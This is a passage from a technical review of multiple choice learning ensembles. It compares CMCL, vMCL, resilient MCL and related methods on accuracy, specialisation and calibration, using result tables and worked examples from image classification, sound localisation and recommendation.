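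Lee and colleagues say that random labels make training more efficient and act as a regulariser, meaning that the noise helps prevent overfitting. The saving in computation is probably small for a classifier, since the exact gradient takes only one subtraction per class. The regularising effect has some precedent in DisturbLabel, a 2016 method that randomly replaces some true labels during training and, according to *Towards Understanding Label Smoothing* (2020), has much the same effect as label smoothing. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) notes that random label flipping and label smoothing have the same expected distribution over labels. But the noisy version isn't always better. When Pereyra and colleagues trained language models on newspaper text, label noise gave a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 77.7, while label smoothing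 gave 76.6.

### Shared features

Feature sharing, the other component, is Lee and colleagues' remedy for specialists that learn too few features. Let $h_m^{l}$ be the features that layer $l$ of member $m$ computes, $W_m^{l}$ the layer's weights and $\phi$ its activation function. With sharing, the layer also receives a random selection of the other members' features:

$$h_m^{l} = \phi\Big(W_m^{l}\Big(h_m^{l-1} + \sum_{n \neq m} \sigma_{nm}^{l} \star h_n^{l-1}\Big)\Big)$$

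Each entry of the mask $\sigma_{nm}^{l}$ is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and $\star$ denotes elementwise multiplication. In an ensemble of five, each member adds the features of an average of 2.8 others to its own at every position.

Sharing makes the members more alike, which can reduce the benefit of averaging them. To limit this, Lee and colleagues draw the masks at random, as in dropout (a method that switches off random units during training), and share only at one early point in the network, just before the first pooling layer. Sharing also has a practical drawback, because no member can run without the early layers of all the others.

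### What each component contributes

Lee and colleagues added the components one at a time to five small networks on CIFAR-10, with each image assigned to one member.

| Ensemble | Oracle error | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.65% | 15.34% |
| MCL | 4.40% | 60.40% |
| CMCL, loss only | 4.49% | 15.65% |
| CMCL, loss and feature sharing | 5.12% | 14.83% |
| CMCL, loss, feature sharing and stochastic labelling | 3.32% | 14.78% |

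The loss alone removes 44.75 of the 45.06 percentage points that separate MCL from the independent ensemble, and it hardly changes the oracle error. This result is the best evidence for the uniform target. It also supports the diagnosis, because the loss acts only on the unassigned members' confidence and, through it, on the assignments. Kim and colleagues, who later proposed a rival method, also credit CMCL with a notably lower top-1 error at a similar oracle error.

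But the loss alone is still 0.31 points worse than ordinary averaging. CMCL beats averaging only with feature sharing, which the independent ensemble in the table doesn't have. Stochastic labelling then lowers the top-1 error by 0.05 points, or five test images in 10,000, but it lowers the oracle error from 5.12% to 3.32%.

Lee and colleagues also published each CMCL member's accuracy on each class, for an ensemble trained with the exact gradient. The members divided the ten classes evenly.

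| Member | Accuracy on its own classes | Highest accuracy on any other class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | airplane 95.8%, cat 94.5% | dog 15.8% |
| 2 | ship 97.3%, truck 96.1% | deer 23.6% |
| 3 | frog 99.2%, horse 98.1% | airplane 4.4% |
| 4 | automobile 98.6%, deer 98.7% | airplane 12.2% |
| 5 | bird 94.0%, dog 91.7% | truck 28.0% |

Under MCL, accuracy outside a member's specialty was 0.0% throughout. The occasional right answers here are expected from nearly uniform predictions, because a tiny difference decides which class comes first.

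An ensemble that always followed the right specialist in this table would be wrong on 3.6% of images. The measured top-1 error is 15.65%, more than four times that. For example, if a picture shows a cat that looks like a dog, member 1 can easily put "cat" first, because its only other class is "airplane", and the oracle error then counts the picture as solved. But member 5 may answer "dog" with more confidence than member 1 has in "cat". The ensemble still faces the hard problem of telling cats from dogs, and now has to solve it by comparing the confidence of two members, neither of which ever trained on cats and dogs as competing labels.

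With both additions in place, Lee and colleagues then varied the overlap $K$.

| Overlap | Top-1 error, 5 members | Top-1 error, 10 members |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 14.78% | 14.28% |
| K = 2 | 14.25% | 13.95% |
| K = 3 | 14.38% | 14.00% |
| K = 4 | 14.49% | 13.94% |
| Independent | 15.34% | 15.34% |

Under plain MCL, increasing the overlap from $K = 1$ to $K = 4$ changed the top-1 error of a five-member ensemble by almost 45 points. Under CMCL, the error varies by only about half a point across the values of $K$. A large overlap helped MCL mainly because it left fewer members overconfident on examples outside their specialty. CMCL's penalty already reduces that overconfidence, so more overlap adds little. Doubling the number of members improves CMCL slightly but does not improve the independent ensemble.

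### Larger networks, and the choice of settings

The main results come from ensembles of five larger networks. In this table, SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is an ordinary classification task that the networks trained on.

| Network | Dataset | Single network | Independent | MCL | CMCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-17 | CIFAR-10 | 10.65% | 8.21% | 45.58% | 7.83% |
| GoogLeNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10.15% | 7.97% | 52.03% | 7.51% |
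| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 14.03% | 10.18% | 53.37% | 8.75% |
| VGGNet-17 | SVHN | 5.22% | 4.10% | 45.30% | 3.92% |
| GoogLeNet-18 | SVHN | 4.59% | 3.60% | 37.92% | 3.44% |
| ResNet-20 | SVHN | 5.31% | 3.94% | 40.91% | 3.68% |

CMCL has the lowest top-1 error in all six rows. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the error falls from 10.18% to 8.75%, a relative reduction of 14%. The other five relative reductions are between 4% and 7%, each less than half a percentage point.

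There are two problems with taking these gains at face value. The first is how Lee and colleagues chose the settings. For each network, they picked the best combination of five values of $\beta$ (0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5) and three values of $K$ (2, 3 and 4). They name no validation set, and their 50,000 training and 10,000 test images make up all of CIFAR-10. So they may well have chosen by test error, which would mean comparing the best of fifteen CMCL results with the result of a single setting for the independent ensemble. If all fifteen settings were equally good and their results varied randomly and independently, the best one would on average look 1.7 standard deviations better than it is. That could account for some of a gain of 0.4 points, but probably not for most of a gain of 1.43. Pereyra and colleagues avoided the problem in the same year by tuning on 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10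 images, which they call common practice.

Feature sharing also makes the comparison uneven, because CMCL used it in these experiments and the independent ensembles in the table did not. Lee and colleagues separately tested both methods with sharing, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and found that it improves the independent ensemble too. With ten members and sharing in both ensembles, CMCL's error was 6.11% lower in relative terms. This is still an advantage, but it is less than half the headline figure of 14%, which was for five members.

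It is also unclear how much of the ResNet result comes from the uniform target. The grid leaves out $K = 1$, so at least two of the five members trained on the label of every image. The example command in Lee and colleagues' released code trains five ResNets with $K = 4$ and $\beta = 0.75$. If those settings produced the 8.75%, four members learned the right label for each image and only one learned to be uniform. Such an ensemble is much closer to an independent ensemble than to a set of specialists.

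### Members that could have known something

The principle behind CMCL concerns members that have learned nothing about an image, but the loss also keeps them in that state by training them to ignore the labels of most images. Mun, Lee and colleagues raised this objection the next year in *Learning to Specialize with Knowledge Distillation for Visual Question Answering* (2018), co-written by Kimin Lee and Jinwoo Shin, two of the researchers behind CMCL. They question whether the uniform distribution is the best target. They worked on systems that answer questions about pictures. Suppose one member specialises in questions like "what is the color of umbrella?" and another in questions like "how many people are wearing glasses?". Both may fail to answer "what is the color of glasses?", although a member trained on both kinds of question could answer it.

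They trained each outsider to imitate a copy of itself from before it specialised, so that it kept its general knowledge. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, five independently trained ResNet-20 networks were 64.60% accurate. CMCL with feature sharing reached 56.30% at $K = 1$ and 63.78% at $K = 3$, while imitation without feature sharing reached 65.27% at $K = 1$. On one set of artificial scenes, CMCL at $K = 3$ beat the independent ensemble by 86.18% to 85.23%. So training towards a uniform target can work well when each class has thousands of examples, as in CIFAR-10, but it loses useful knowledge when examples are scarce. Tian and colleagues also object that CMCL neglects the diversity of the members.

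### Right answers at 27% confidence

Lee and colleagues call their predictions confident, but they measured entropy and error rates, not calibration. Simple arithmetic suggests that the averaged prediction is badly calibrated. Suppose that on a picture of a ship the specialist gives "ship" 0.97 and four outsiders give it exactly 0.1 each. The average is

$$\frac{0.97 + 4 \times 0.1}{5} = 0.274$$

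Every other class averages 0.08, so the ensemble predicts "ship" with 27% confidence. If the specialist's 0.97 is accurate, that prediction is right 97% of the time. The closer the outsiders' predictions are to their uniform target, the more averaging them in dilutes the specialist's prediction.

If $K$ of an ensemble's $M$ members predict with full confidence and the others predict uniformly over $C$ classes, the confidence of the averaged prediction is at most $K/M + (M-K)/(MC)$. For five members and ten classes, this maximum implies a lower limit on the expected calibration error (ECE) at the accuracies that Lee and colleagues measured.

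| Overlap | Highest average confidence | Measured accuracy | Lowest possible ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.28 | 85.2% | 0.57 |
| K = 2 | 0.46 | 85.8% | 0.40 |
| K = 3 | 0.64 | 85.6% | 0.22 |
| K = 4 | 0.82 | 85.5% | 0.04 |

Real outsiders' predictions won't be exactly uniform, so the actual values may differ. But the table shows that overlap could greatly affect CMCL's calibration, even though it hardly affects its accuracy. Label smoothing provides related evidence. At $\beta = 1$, the average of the members' training targets is a smoothed label, with a fraction $(M-K)/M$ of the probability spread evenly over the classes. That fraction is 0.8 at $K = 1$ and 0.2 at $K = 4$. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) reports that label smoothing increased the ECE of CIFAR-10 ensembles, particularly at strengths of 0.2 and above.

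The members may be perfectly well calibrated, since an outsider that gives each of ten classes 0.1 is right about 10% of the time. Averaging them causes the miscalibration. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, proved a result that is especially relevant to specialists. If average confidence matches accuracy for every member and for the ensemble, then the ensemble can't be more accurate than its average member. In the example, each member has 97% accuracy on a fifth of the images and 10% on the rest, so the members' mean accuracy is 27%, and an ensemble that is right 97% of the time must be underconfident.

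Familiar images can be separated from unfamiliar ones even when confidence on both is low. If familiar images score about 0.27 and unfamiliar ones, for which every member's prediction is uniform, score 0.10, a threshold of 0.2 separates them. (Lee and colleagues did find high entropy on images of house numbers in members trained only on CIFAR-10.) But anyone who reads 0.27 as the probability of being right will reject answers that are almost always correct.

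One reply is to rescale the average afterwards. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) describes this method, pool-then-calibrate, which combines the members and then fits a single temperature $T$ on validation data. Each averaged probability $\bar{p}_c$ is replaced with $\bar{p}_c^{\,1/T}$, divided by the sum of these powers over all classes. In the example, $T = 0.22$ turns 0.274 into 0.97. Wu and Gales tested rescaling on ordinary ensembles for CIFAR-100. It reduced the ECE from 0.116 to 0.022 with small networks, but made almost no difference with one type of larger network because the ECE was already 0.016.

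*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that rescaling can change the ensemble's answer only if it is applied to the members before averaging. For CMCL, rescaling first would hardly help. Even a specialist with a confidence of 1 can only bring the average up to 0.28, and sharpening the non-specialists' predictions would bring back the confident errors that the loss removed.

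One weakness of rescaling the average is that very different sets of predictions can have the same average. Five members that each give "ship" 0.274 produce the same average for "ship" as one specialist at 0.97 and four non-specialists with uniform predictions, but the five deserve much less confidence. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves for two classes that an average of calibrated scores is itself calibrated only if it keeps all the information the separate scores contain about the label. A temperature as low as $T = 0.22$ also magnifies small differences between classes. If an unfamiliar image gets an average of 0.15 for one class and equal shares for the rest, this temperature raises the 0.15 to nearly 0.5.

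Another reply is to stop averaging and use the most confident member, which gives 0.97 in the example. Lee and colleagues did this in an experiment on separating the foreground of a photograph from its background, taking the prediction of the member with the lowest entropy. With five members, CMCL's error was up to 6.77% lower, in relative terms, than the independent ensemble's. They reported the best test result for each method, so this figure may also be somewhat optimistic. But selection hides disagreement. If a ship specialist and an airplane specialist both have 0.97 confidence, averaging gives a tie at 0.25, while selection gives one of the two answers at 0.97.

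Selection also requires that a confidence of 0.97 mean the same thing for every member. *Auto-Fill* (2026), which uses three specialist language models to fill in missing values in tables, calibrates each specialist separately. It uses held-out data to fit a non-decreasing function from each specialist's raw confidence to its observed accuracy, then uses the calibrated values to choose a specialist or abstain.

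The same calibration procedure couldn't fix plain MCL. A two-class specialist that gives about 0.97 on every picture is right on a fifth of them, so calibration would map its 0.97 to roughly 0.2 whether the picture showed a dog or a ship. Calibration works only if the member's raw confidence is already higher on its own classes than on the others. CMCL's loss trains members to have this difference, and a rescaling step fitted afterwards can then correct their confidence scores.

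## The case for limiting only harmful confidence and learning which member to trust

CMCL trains a dog-and-cat specialist to give every class the same probability on a picture of a ship. Tian and colleagues objected in 2019 that such a prediction is "meaningless for the candidates pool", the set of alternative answers that MCL was designed to produce, because it favours no answer. They also argue that the KL penalty reduces the members' diversity along with their confidence. In their view, a confident wrong answer matters only if it risks making the ensemble's combined answer wrong. Their versatile MCL (vMCL) therefore penalises confidence only in that case, and it trains an extra network to predict how much weight each member deserves.

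The argument is stronger for ambiguous inputs than for ordinary photographs. If a blurred picture could show a dog or a wolf, seeing both candidates helps the user. But when a picture clearly shows a ship, a confident prediction of "dog" is no more useful than a uniform prediction.

### The vMCL objective

MCL and CMCL give each member's prediction the same weight, $1/M$. In vMCL, a choice network looks at image $x_i$ and outputs a weight $w_i^m$ for each member. The weights sum to one, and the combined prediction for class $c$ is

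$$P_{\text{opt}}(c \mid x_i) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_i^m \, P_m(c \mid x_i)$$

The full objective has three terms for each image:

$$L_{\text{V}} = \min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_i^m \, \ell\big(y_i, P_m(y \mid x_i)\big) + \ell(v_i, w_i) + \alpha \sum_{c \neq y_i} \max\big(P_{\text{opt}}(c \mid x_i) - P_{\text{opt}}(y_i \mid x_i) + \beta,\; 0\big) \Big]$$

As before, exactly one indicator $v_i^m$ equals 1 for each image. The first term is the oracle loss. The second is a cross-entropy that trains the choice network to give all its weight to the winning member. The third, the confident hinge loss, is zero if the right class leads every other class by at least $\beta$ in the combined prediction. Otherwise it grows in proportion to the shortfall. $\beta$ is a margin between probabilities here, but in CMCL it was the weight of the penalty. The hinge loss is weighted by $\alpha$, which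 Tian and colleagues set to 1 after finding that its value made little difference.

The image goes to the member with the lowest cross-entropy, as in plain MCL. Unlike in CMCL, a member's confidence therefore has no separate effect on the assignment.

### What the hinge limits

Tian and colleagues illustrate their design with three members that answer "dog", "cat" and "cow", with weights of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. Suppose the picture shows a dog, there are ten classes, and both wrong members are 99% confident.

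| | Weight | Dog | Cat | Cow | Each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.970 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.001 |
| Combined | | 0.873 | 0.082 | 0.023 | 0.003 |

With $\beta = 0.3$, the hinge term for "cat" is $\max(0.082 - 0.873 + 0.3, 0) = \max(-0.491, 0) = 0$. The terms for all the other classes are also zero, so B can remain 99% confident that the dog is a cat. Under CMCL with a penalty weight of 1, B and C would each add 3.82 to the loss.

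The hinge limits the combined prediction. If the right class leads by at least $\beta$, no wrong class can have more than $(1-\beta)/2$, which is 0.35 for a margin of 0.3. But a member with a weight of 0.08 contributes at most 0.08 to any class, so this limit doesn't restrict its own confidence. It is therefore imprecise to say that vMCL caps a member's confidence on unassigned examples. Tian and colleagues write that the loss can prevent confident errors by non-specialists, but also that a hypothesis with a probability of 0.9 goes unpunished if it doesn't affect the final prediction. The second description matches the formula.

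The accuracies they published for each member and class also support this. Of the fifty combinations of five vMCL members and ten CIFAR-10 classes, 37 have an accuracy of 0.0%. Member 2, for example, classified 99.0% of dogs and 99.5% of trucks correctly, but 0.0% of every other class. Plain MCL produced the same pattern. Every member of their CMCL ensemble, by contrast, classified between 4.0% and 47.5% of cats correctly, as one would expect of nearly uniform predictions.

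Even when the hinge is above zero, it has little direct effect on a very confident member. If A, B and C had equal weights, "cat" and "cow" would each have a combined probability of 0.331 and "dog" 0.324, for a hinge loss of 0.61. Training could reduce this loss by making B less sure of "cat" or by giving B less weight. The gradient on B's "cat" score is only 0.004, because a softmax output near 1 hardly responds to small changes in the scores, while the gradient on B's score in the choice network is 0.32. CMCL's penalty would give B's "cat" score a gradient of 0.89. Going by the formulas, training with vMCL mostly lowers a confident outsider's weight rather than its confidence.

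The weights solve one of CMCL's problems. Averaging a specialist with four uniform members reduced a 97% confidence to 27%, but with the weights, the combined confidence in the table is 87%. Tian and colleagues report that most of their combined probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images were close to 1. They didn't measure calibration, so it's unclear whether these probabilities were accurate or too high.

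### Labels for the choice network

The choice network takes as input the features of all the members, joined into one vector. In their experiments, Tian and colleagues placed it after the members' last convolutional layer. Its training labels come from the MCL assignment. Each image's label is a vector with a 1 for the winning member and 0 for the rest. The labels can change during training as the members' specialties change.

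This looks like a mixture of experts, an older design in which a gating network also outputs a weight for each member. Tian and colleagues say the main difference is that a gate has no labels of its own, so its training depends only on whether the combined output is correct.

A small calculation shows why labels can matter. Suppose three members give the right class probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.30, but their current weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If a gate trains on the cross-entropy of the combined prediction, its gradient moves the weights toward each member's share of the combined probability for the right class. Those shares are 0.07, 0.16 and 0.03 out of 0.26, or 27%, 62% and 12%. The second member still has the largest target, although it is the least accurate of the three, because it started with most of the weight. The choice network's label is 1 for the first member and 0 for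 the others, whatever the current weights are. (The hinge also trains the choice network through the combined prediction, so vMCL has some of the gate's behaviour as well.)

Tian and colleagues warn that a mixture of experts may fail to produce diverse answers, and Castres Saint Martin and colleagues observed this in product recommendation. When they replaced their winner-takes-all training with a learned gate that selects one expert for each customer, the experts became indistinguishable. The average cosine similarity between their outputs was 1.00 on all three datasets, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 under winner-takes-all training. They tested only one gate design on one kind of task, but the result supports defining specialties by which expert wins.

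When different members specialise in cats and dogs, vMCL has the same problem as CMCL in comparing the two specialists. The choice network is better suited to comparing them because it is trained directly on which one to trust. Even so, most of the ensemble's remaining errors come from combining the members. On CIFAR-10 the top-1 error was 12.03% and the oracle error was 1.37%, so in 89% of the cases where the ensemble was wrong, at least one member was right.

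### The ablation and the margin

Tian and colleagues tested vMCL on CIFAR-10 with and without two of its techniques, the choice network and shared layers. With shared layers, all members use the same first few convolutional layers, which therefore learn from every image. CMCL instead exchanges features between members at random.

With both techniques, the top-1 error was 12.03%, compared with 15.74% for the independent ensemble. The three versions that lacked one or both techniques had top-1 errors between 13.64% and 15.14%. However, one of those three versions had a lower oracle error than the full method, at 1.14% compared with 1.37%.

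Plain MCL had a top-1 error of 54.95% in this experiment (58.56% in the main comparison). Two of the four vMCL versions had no choice network and weighted all members equally, and their error was still at most 15.14%. This does not establish that limiting only harmful confidence is enough to repair the average, because with equal weights the hinge penalises more than harmful confidence. For example, if one specialist gives the right class 0.97 and the other four members are exactly uniform, the right class leads by only 0.19. With a margin of 0.3, the hinge loss is 0.96, even though the ensemble is right and no member is confidently wrong.

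A single specialist can't produce a lead above $1/M$ in an equal average, however confident it is. A larger lead requires other members to favour the right class too, so the hinge trains them on the labels of images assigned to other members, much as a larger overlap $K$ would. Tian and colleagues recommend a margin above $1/M$ when there is no choice network. The low error of these versions therefore isn't evidence that an ensemble can average its members equally without training them on images assigned to others.

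Tian and colleagues also varied the margin and found the results "quite stable" on each dataset. The best values were 0.3 on CIFAR-10, 0.8 on SVHN and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. With ten classes, a margin of 0.3 requires the combined probability of the right class to be at least 0.37, while a margin of 0.8 requires at least 0.82. The stable results make sense despite this difference if the choice network usually puts nearly all the weight on one confident specialist. The right class then leads by more than 0.8 on most training images, and the hinge is zero at all three settings. The exact optimum probably means little, particularly since they don't mention a validation set for choosing it.

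### Scores in regression

A classifier can express doubt by spreading its probability over many classes, but a regression model predicts a number or a position, and no single value means "unsure". CMCL's uniform target therefore has no direct equivalent in regression. Learned weights can still be used, and *Resilient Multiple Choice Learning* (Letzelter, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) adapts vMCL's choice network to problems that can have several correct answers at once. Its main example is finding the direction of each source in a recording of overlapping sounds.

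The network has several output heads, each predicting one direction, called a hypothesis. For every true direction, training updates only the closest hypothesis. If all hypotheses then count equally, the network is overconfident in a different way, because it gives a direction from which sound rarely comes as much weight as a common one.

For example, suppose the source is at 10° in 90% of recordings of a certain kind and at 100° in the other 10%, and two hypotheses predict exactly these angles. With equal weights, the model assigns the rare direction a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1. The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures this error as the misplaced probability times the distance it has to move, here 0.4 × 90° = 36°. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would reduce the EMD to zero without changing either predicted angle.

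To learn such weights, Letzelter and colleagues gave each hypothesis a second head that outputs a score $\gamma_m(x)$ between 0 and 1. Write $W_i$ for the set of winners on recording $i$, meaning the hypotheses that are closest to at least one true direction. The scoring loss is

$$L_{\text{score}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \sum_{m \in W_i} \ln \gamma_m(x_i) + \sum_{m \notin W_i} \ln\big(1 - \gamma_m(x_i)\big) \Big]$$

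The total loss is the winner-takes-all loss plus the scoring loss multiplied by an adjustable weight. The hypothesis at 100° wins 10% of the time, so its expected scoring loss at a score of $\gamma$ is $-0.1 \ln \gamma - 0.9 \ln(1-\gamma)$. This is 0.69 at a score of 0.5 and reaches its minimum, 0.33, at the correct score of 0.1.

In vMCL the weights come from one softmax, so raising one lowers the others. Resilient MCL scores each hypothesis separately, because several can win on the same recording, and then divides the scores by their sum. It also has no hinge term, so only the scores can correct the overconfidence.

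### A partition of the possible answers

Letzelter and colleagues interpret the trained model as a map of the possible answers. Hypothesis $m$ has a cell containing every answer that is closer to it than to any other hypothesis:

$$\mathcal{Y}_m(x) = \big\{\, y : \ell(f_m(x), y) < \ell(f_r(x), y) \ \text{for every } r \neq m \,\big\}$$

Geometers call such a division a Voronoi tessellation. In the example, the two cells meet at 55°, halfway between the hypotheses. If training with squared error reaches its optimum and each recording has one true answer $Y$, then

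$$f_m(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid Y \in \mathcal{Y}_m(x)\big], \qquad \gamma_m(x) = \mathbb{P}\big(Y \in \mathcal{Y}_m(x)\big)$$

The hypothesis is the average answer within its cell, and the score is the probability that the answer falls in that cell. Together, the hypotheses and scores describe a whole distribution. The simplest version places all of a cell's probability at its hypothesis, and another spreads it evenly over the cell. Merging the hypotheses into their weighted average gives 19° in the example, but no sound ever comes from that direction. Letzelter and colleagues therefore keep the hypotheses separate, while vMCL combines its members' predictions.

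The formula for $f_m$ holds only for cells with a non-zero probability. If no answer falls in a hypothesis's cell for a certain kind of input, winner-takes-all training doesn't constrain the hypothesis there, so it can be anywhere. This is the regression counterpart of giving a dog-and-cat specialist an image of a ship. The score can't improve such a hypothesis, but it can fall to nearly zero so that the hypothesis no longer counts.

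Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*, point out that placing all the probability at single points misses how answers vary within a cell. A smooth bump around each hypothesis is one alternative, but wide bumps spill into neighbouring cells, so the scores no longer equal the cells' probabilities. The paper therefore cuts each bump off at the edge of its cell and rescales it. The estimate then approaches the true distribution as the number of hypotheses grows, whatever the width of the bumps, provided training reaches its optimum.

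### Locating sounds

The 2023 experiments used simulated recordings with up to one, two or three simultaneous sources. The table gives errors in degrees for rooms without echoes. The EMD measures the error of all the hypotheses and their weights together, while the oracle error is the average distance from each true source to its closest hypothesis.

| Model | EMD, 1 source | EMD, up to 2 | EMD, up to 3 | Oracle, 1 source | Oracle, up to 2 | Oracle, up to 3 |
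|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis | 3.97 | 24.69 | 39.66 | 3.97 | 24.69 | 39.66 |
| Independent ensemble of 5 | 4.05 | 21.64 | 34.34 | 1.24 | 16.91 | 28.82 |
| Plain MCL, 5 hypotheses | 48.22 | 44.41 | 41.83 | 3.56 | 6.53 | 10.44 |
| Resilient MCL, 5 hypotheses | 7.04 | 13.87 | 20.76 | 3.85 | 7.16 | 11.29 |

As in image classification, plain MCL has a low oracle error but a very poor combined prediction. The scores reduce its EMD from 48.22° to 7.04° for one source and halve it for up to three. In rooms with echoes, resilient MCL also has the lowest EMD with up to two sources (24.45°) and up to three (32.28°). But with only one source, a single hypothesis does better (3.97° against 7.04°) because it can't assign probability to wrong alternatives.

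Letzelter and colleagues acknowledge that their fix slightly worsens the best hypothesis, "for a reason that is yet to be determined". In the table, the oracle error rises by 8% to 10%. With echoes, it rises by about the same amount for two or three sources, but not for one, where it is 5.74° with the fix and 5.81° with plain MCL. One possible cause is that the scores and the hypotheses share features, so the scoring loss changes the features the hypotheses depend on. Nobody has tested this explanation here.

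More hypotheses don't necessarily help. Going from five to twenty reduced the oracle error for up to two sources from 7.16° to 3.61°, but increased the EMD from 13.87° to 16.04°. Letzelter and colleagues suggest that errors in the scores may accumulate. If so, the limiting factor is again choosing which hypothesis to trust.

### Other ways to recombine hypotheses

A different problem is that some hypotheses never win and so never learn. Annealed MCL, a method from Perera and colleagues, addresses this by sharing updates among members early in training. A learned score can mark such a hypothesis as useless, but the hypothesis is still wasted. An earlier remedy gives every losing hypothesis a small constant share of the update, but this pulls them all toward the average answer.

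With annealing, the hypotheses all start at the average answer and separate as the temperature falls. Perera and colleagues show that, for squared error, the first split happens at a temperature of twice the largest variance of the answers. If the answers 0 and 10 are equally likely, the variance is 25, so two hypotheses both settle at 5 until the temperature drops below 50, when they begin to move apart. But by the end of training only the winner is updated, so annealing alone doesn't correct a confident loser. Perera and colleagues keep the learned scores and interpret the output as a mixture weighted by them.

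Resilient and annealed MCL both provide a weighted mixture for recombining the hypotheses. Castres Saint Martin and colleagues, who adopted the annealing for COMPOTE, overlook this when they write that existing work doesn't address recombination. Their own rule needs no scores, because it ranks each product by the highest probability any hypothesis gives it.

They prove that the hypotheses divide the catalogue among themselves at the optimum of the winner-takes-all loss. Each one keeps the true probabilities of its own products, rescaled to sum to one, and assigns zero probability to every other product. Suppose a customer's next purchase is one of four products, and there are three hypotheses.

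| Product | True probability | Hypothesis that covers it | Its probability there | Highest probability | Score-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.34 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.34 |
| c | 0.10 | 3 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.10 |
| d | 0.06 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.06 |

The maximum ranks the products correctly, except that it ties a and b. Castres Saint Martin and colleagues prove that such ties at a probability of 1 are the only exception, and they advise against using too many hypotheses because that makes ties more likely. Hypothesis 2 is also overconfident, since it gives product b a probability of 1 when customers buy it only 34% of the time. Correct scores, here 0.50, 0.34 and 0.16, would break the tie and recover the true probabilities exactly. An equal average would give the same order as the maximum, including the tie, so the theorem alone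 is no reason to prefer the maximum to averaging.

Taking the maximum suits recommendation, where a purchase history leaves several products plausible and each hypothesis can cover some of them. But a picture of a ship has only one right label, so the ship specialist covers all the probability and the optimum places no restriction on the other members. If any of them are more confident than the specialist, taking the maximum selects one of their wrong answers.

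COMPOTE uses score heads only to steady its training. On a dataset of industrial and scientific products, the best weight for the scoring loss raised NDCG@5, a measure of how high the next purchase ranks among the top five suggestions, from 1.82% to 1.91%. Two of the six weights tested made it worse. An oracle that knows the next purchase and picks the hypothesis that scores it highest gives an estimate of how much better selection could help. It raised NDCG@5 from 2.45% to 3.75% for musical instruments, and from 4.01% to 7.78% for video games. No learned score could close the whole gap, because the oracle knows the next purchase and a purchase history often doesn't determine it.

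### Weights learned on familiar data

All the learned weights and scores depend on the training data. In vMCL, the choice network learns which member wins on images that the members also trained on. A member can win on a training image because it has memorised the image, so the win doesn't reliably predict which member will be best on a new image of the same class.

The problem is worse for images of a kind that no member has seen. The choice network's weights must sum to one, so it divides the full weight among the members even for a photograph of a house number, just as softmax divides the full probability among the classes. If an airplane specialist receives a weight of 0.9 and gives "airplane" a probability of 0.97, the ensemble predicts "airplane" with at least 87% confidence. Unusually even weights might reveal such an image, but the objective doesn't train the network to produce them.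 CMCL's penalty at least trains each member to make uncertain predictions on real photographs outside its specialty. A vMCL member gets little of this training, because the hinge stops acting once the choice network has learned to give the member little weight on those photographs.

Resilient MCL scores each hypothesis separately, so all the scores could in principle be low, which would mean no hypothesis deserves trust. But each training example with a true answer has at least one winner, so the scoring loss never includes an example on which every score should be zero. The scores are finally divided by their sum, which removes any sign that their total was low. For example, scores of 0.05 and 0.01 become 0.83 and 0.17.

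Letzelter and colleagues say their probabilistic interpretation holds in theory only when training and test examples come from the same distribution. They propose checking the hypotheses on an external validation set and using calibration techniques to find and reduce errors. A validation set would expose misplaced trust only if it contained the kinds of unfamiliar input the model later receives.

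## The case for an explicit "not my class" output

Under both CMCL and vMCL, a specialist can choose only among the dataset's own classes. Kim and colleagues argued in 2021 that this makes its output ambiguous. In an ensemble with one specialist for dogs and one for airplanes, CMCL trains the dog specialist to output 50% "dog" and 50% "airplane" for a picture of an airplane. It would produce the same output for a blurred picture that was equally likely to show either. Kim and colleagues think it makes more sense for the dog specialist to reject the airplane with 100% confidence.

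Every CMCL member trains on thousands of unassigned images, and it can learn from them that airplanes aren't dogs. CMCL's uniform target suits a member that has learned nothing about an image, so it doesn't express this knowledge and gives "dog" as much probability as "airplane". Kim and colleagues' auxiliary-class MCL (AMCL) therefore adds an output to each member, meaning "not one of my classes", and trains the member to put all its probability there on unassigned examples.

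### The dustbin class

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) had already used such an output in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained a general network on a large collection of photographs, then added specialists for groups of classes it tended to confuse, such as types of mushroom. Each specialist merged all the other classes into a single "dustbin" class. Half of its training pictures came from its own group and half from the rest of the dataset, so it had plenty of examples to reject. Unlike in MCL, Hinton and colleagues chose the groups before training the specialists.

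They also used the dustbin probability when combining the networks. Their method searches for the distribution over all classes that is closest to the predictions of the general network and the relevant specialists. For each specialist, it compares the dustbin probability with the total probability that the combined distribution gives to the classes in that dustbin. A specialist with 0.99 on its dustbin therefore pulls the combined probability of its own classes toward 0.01. AMCL deletes the extra output before combining the members, which matters when every member rejects a picture.

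### The auxiliary class in the loss

With $C$ classes, an AMCL member has $C+1$ outputs. Write $a_m(x)$ for the probability that member $m$ gives to the extra one. In the first phase of training, the loss is

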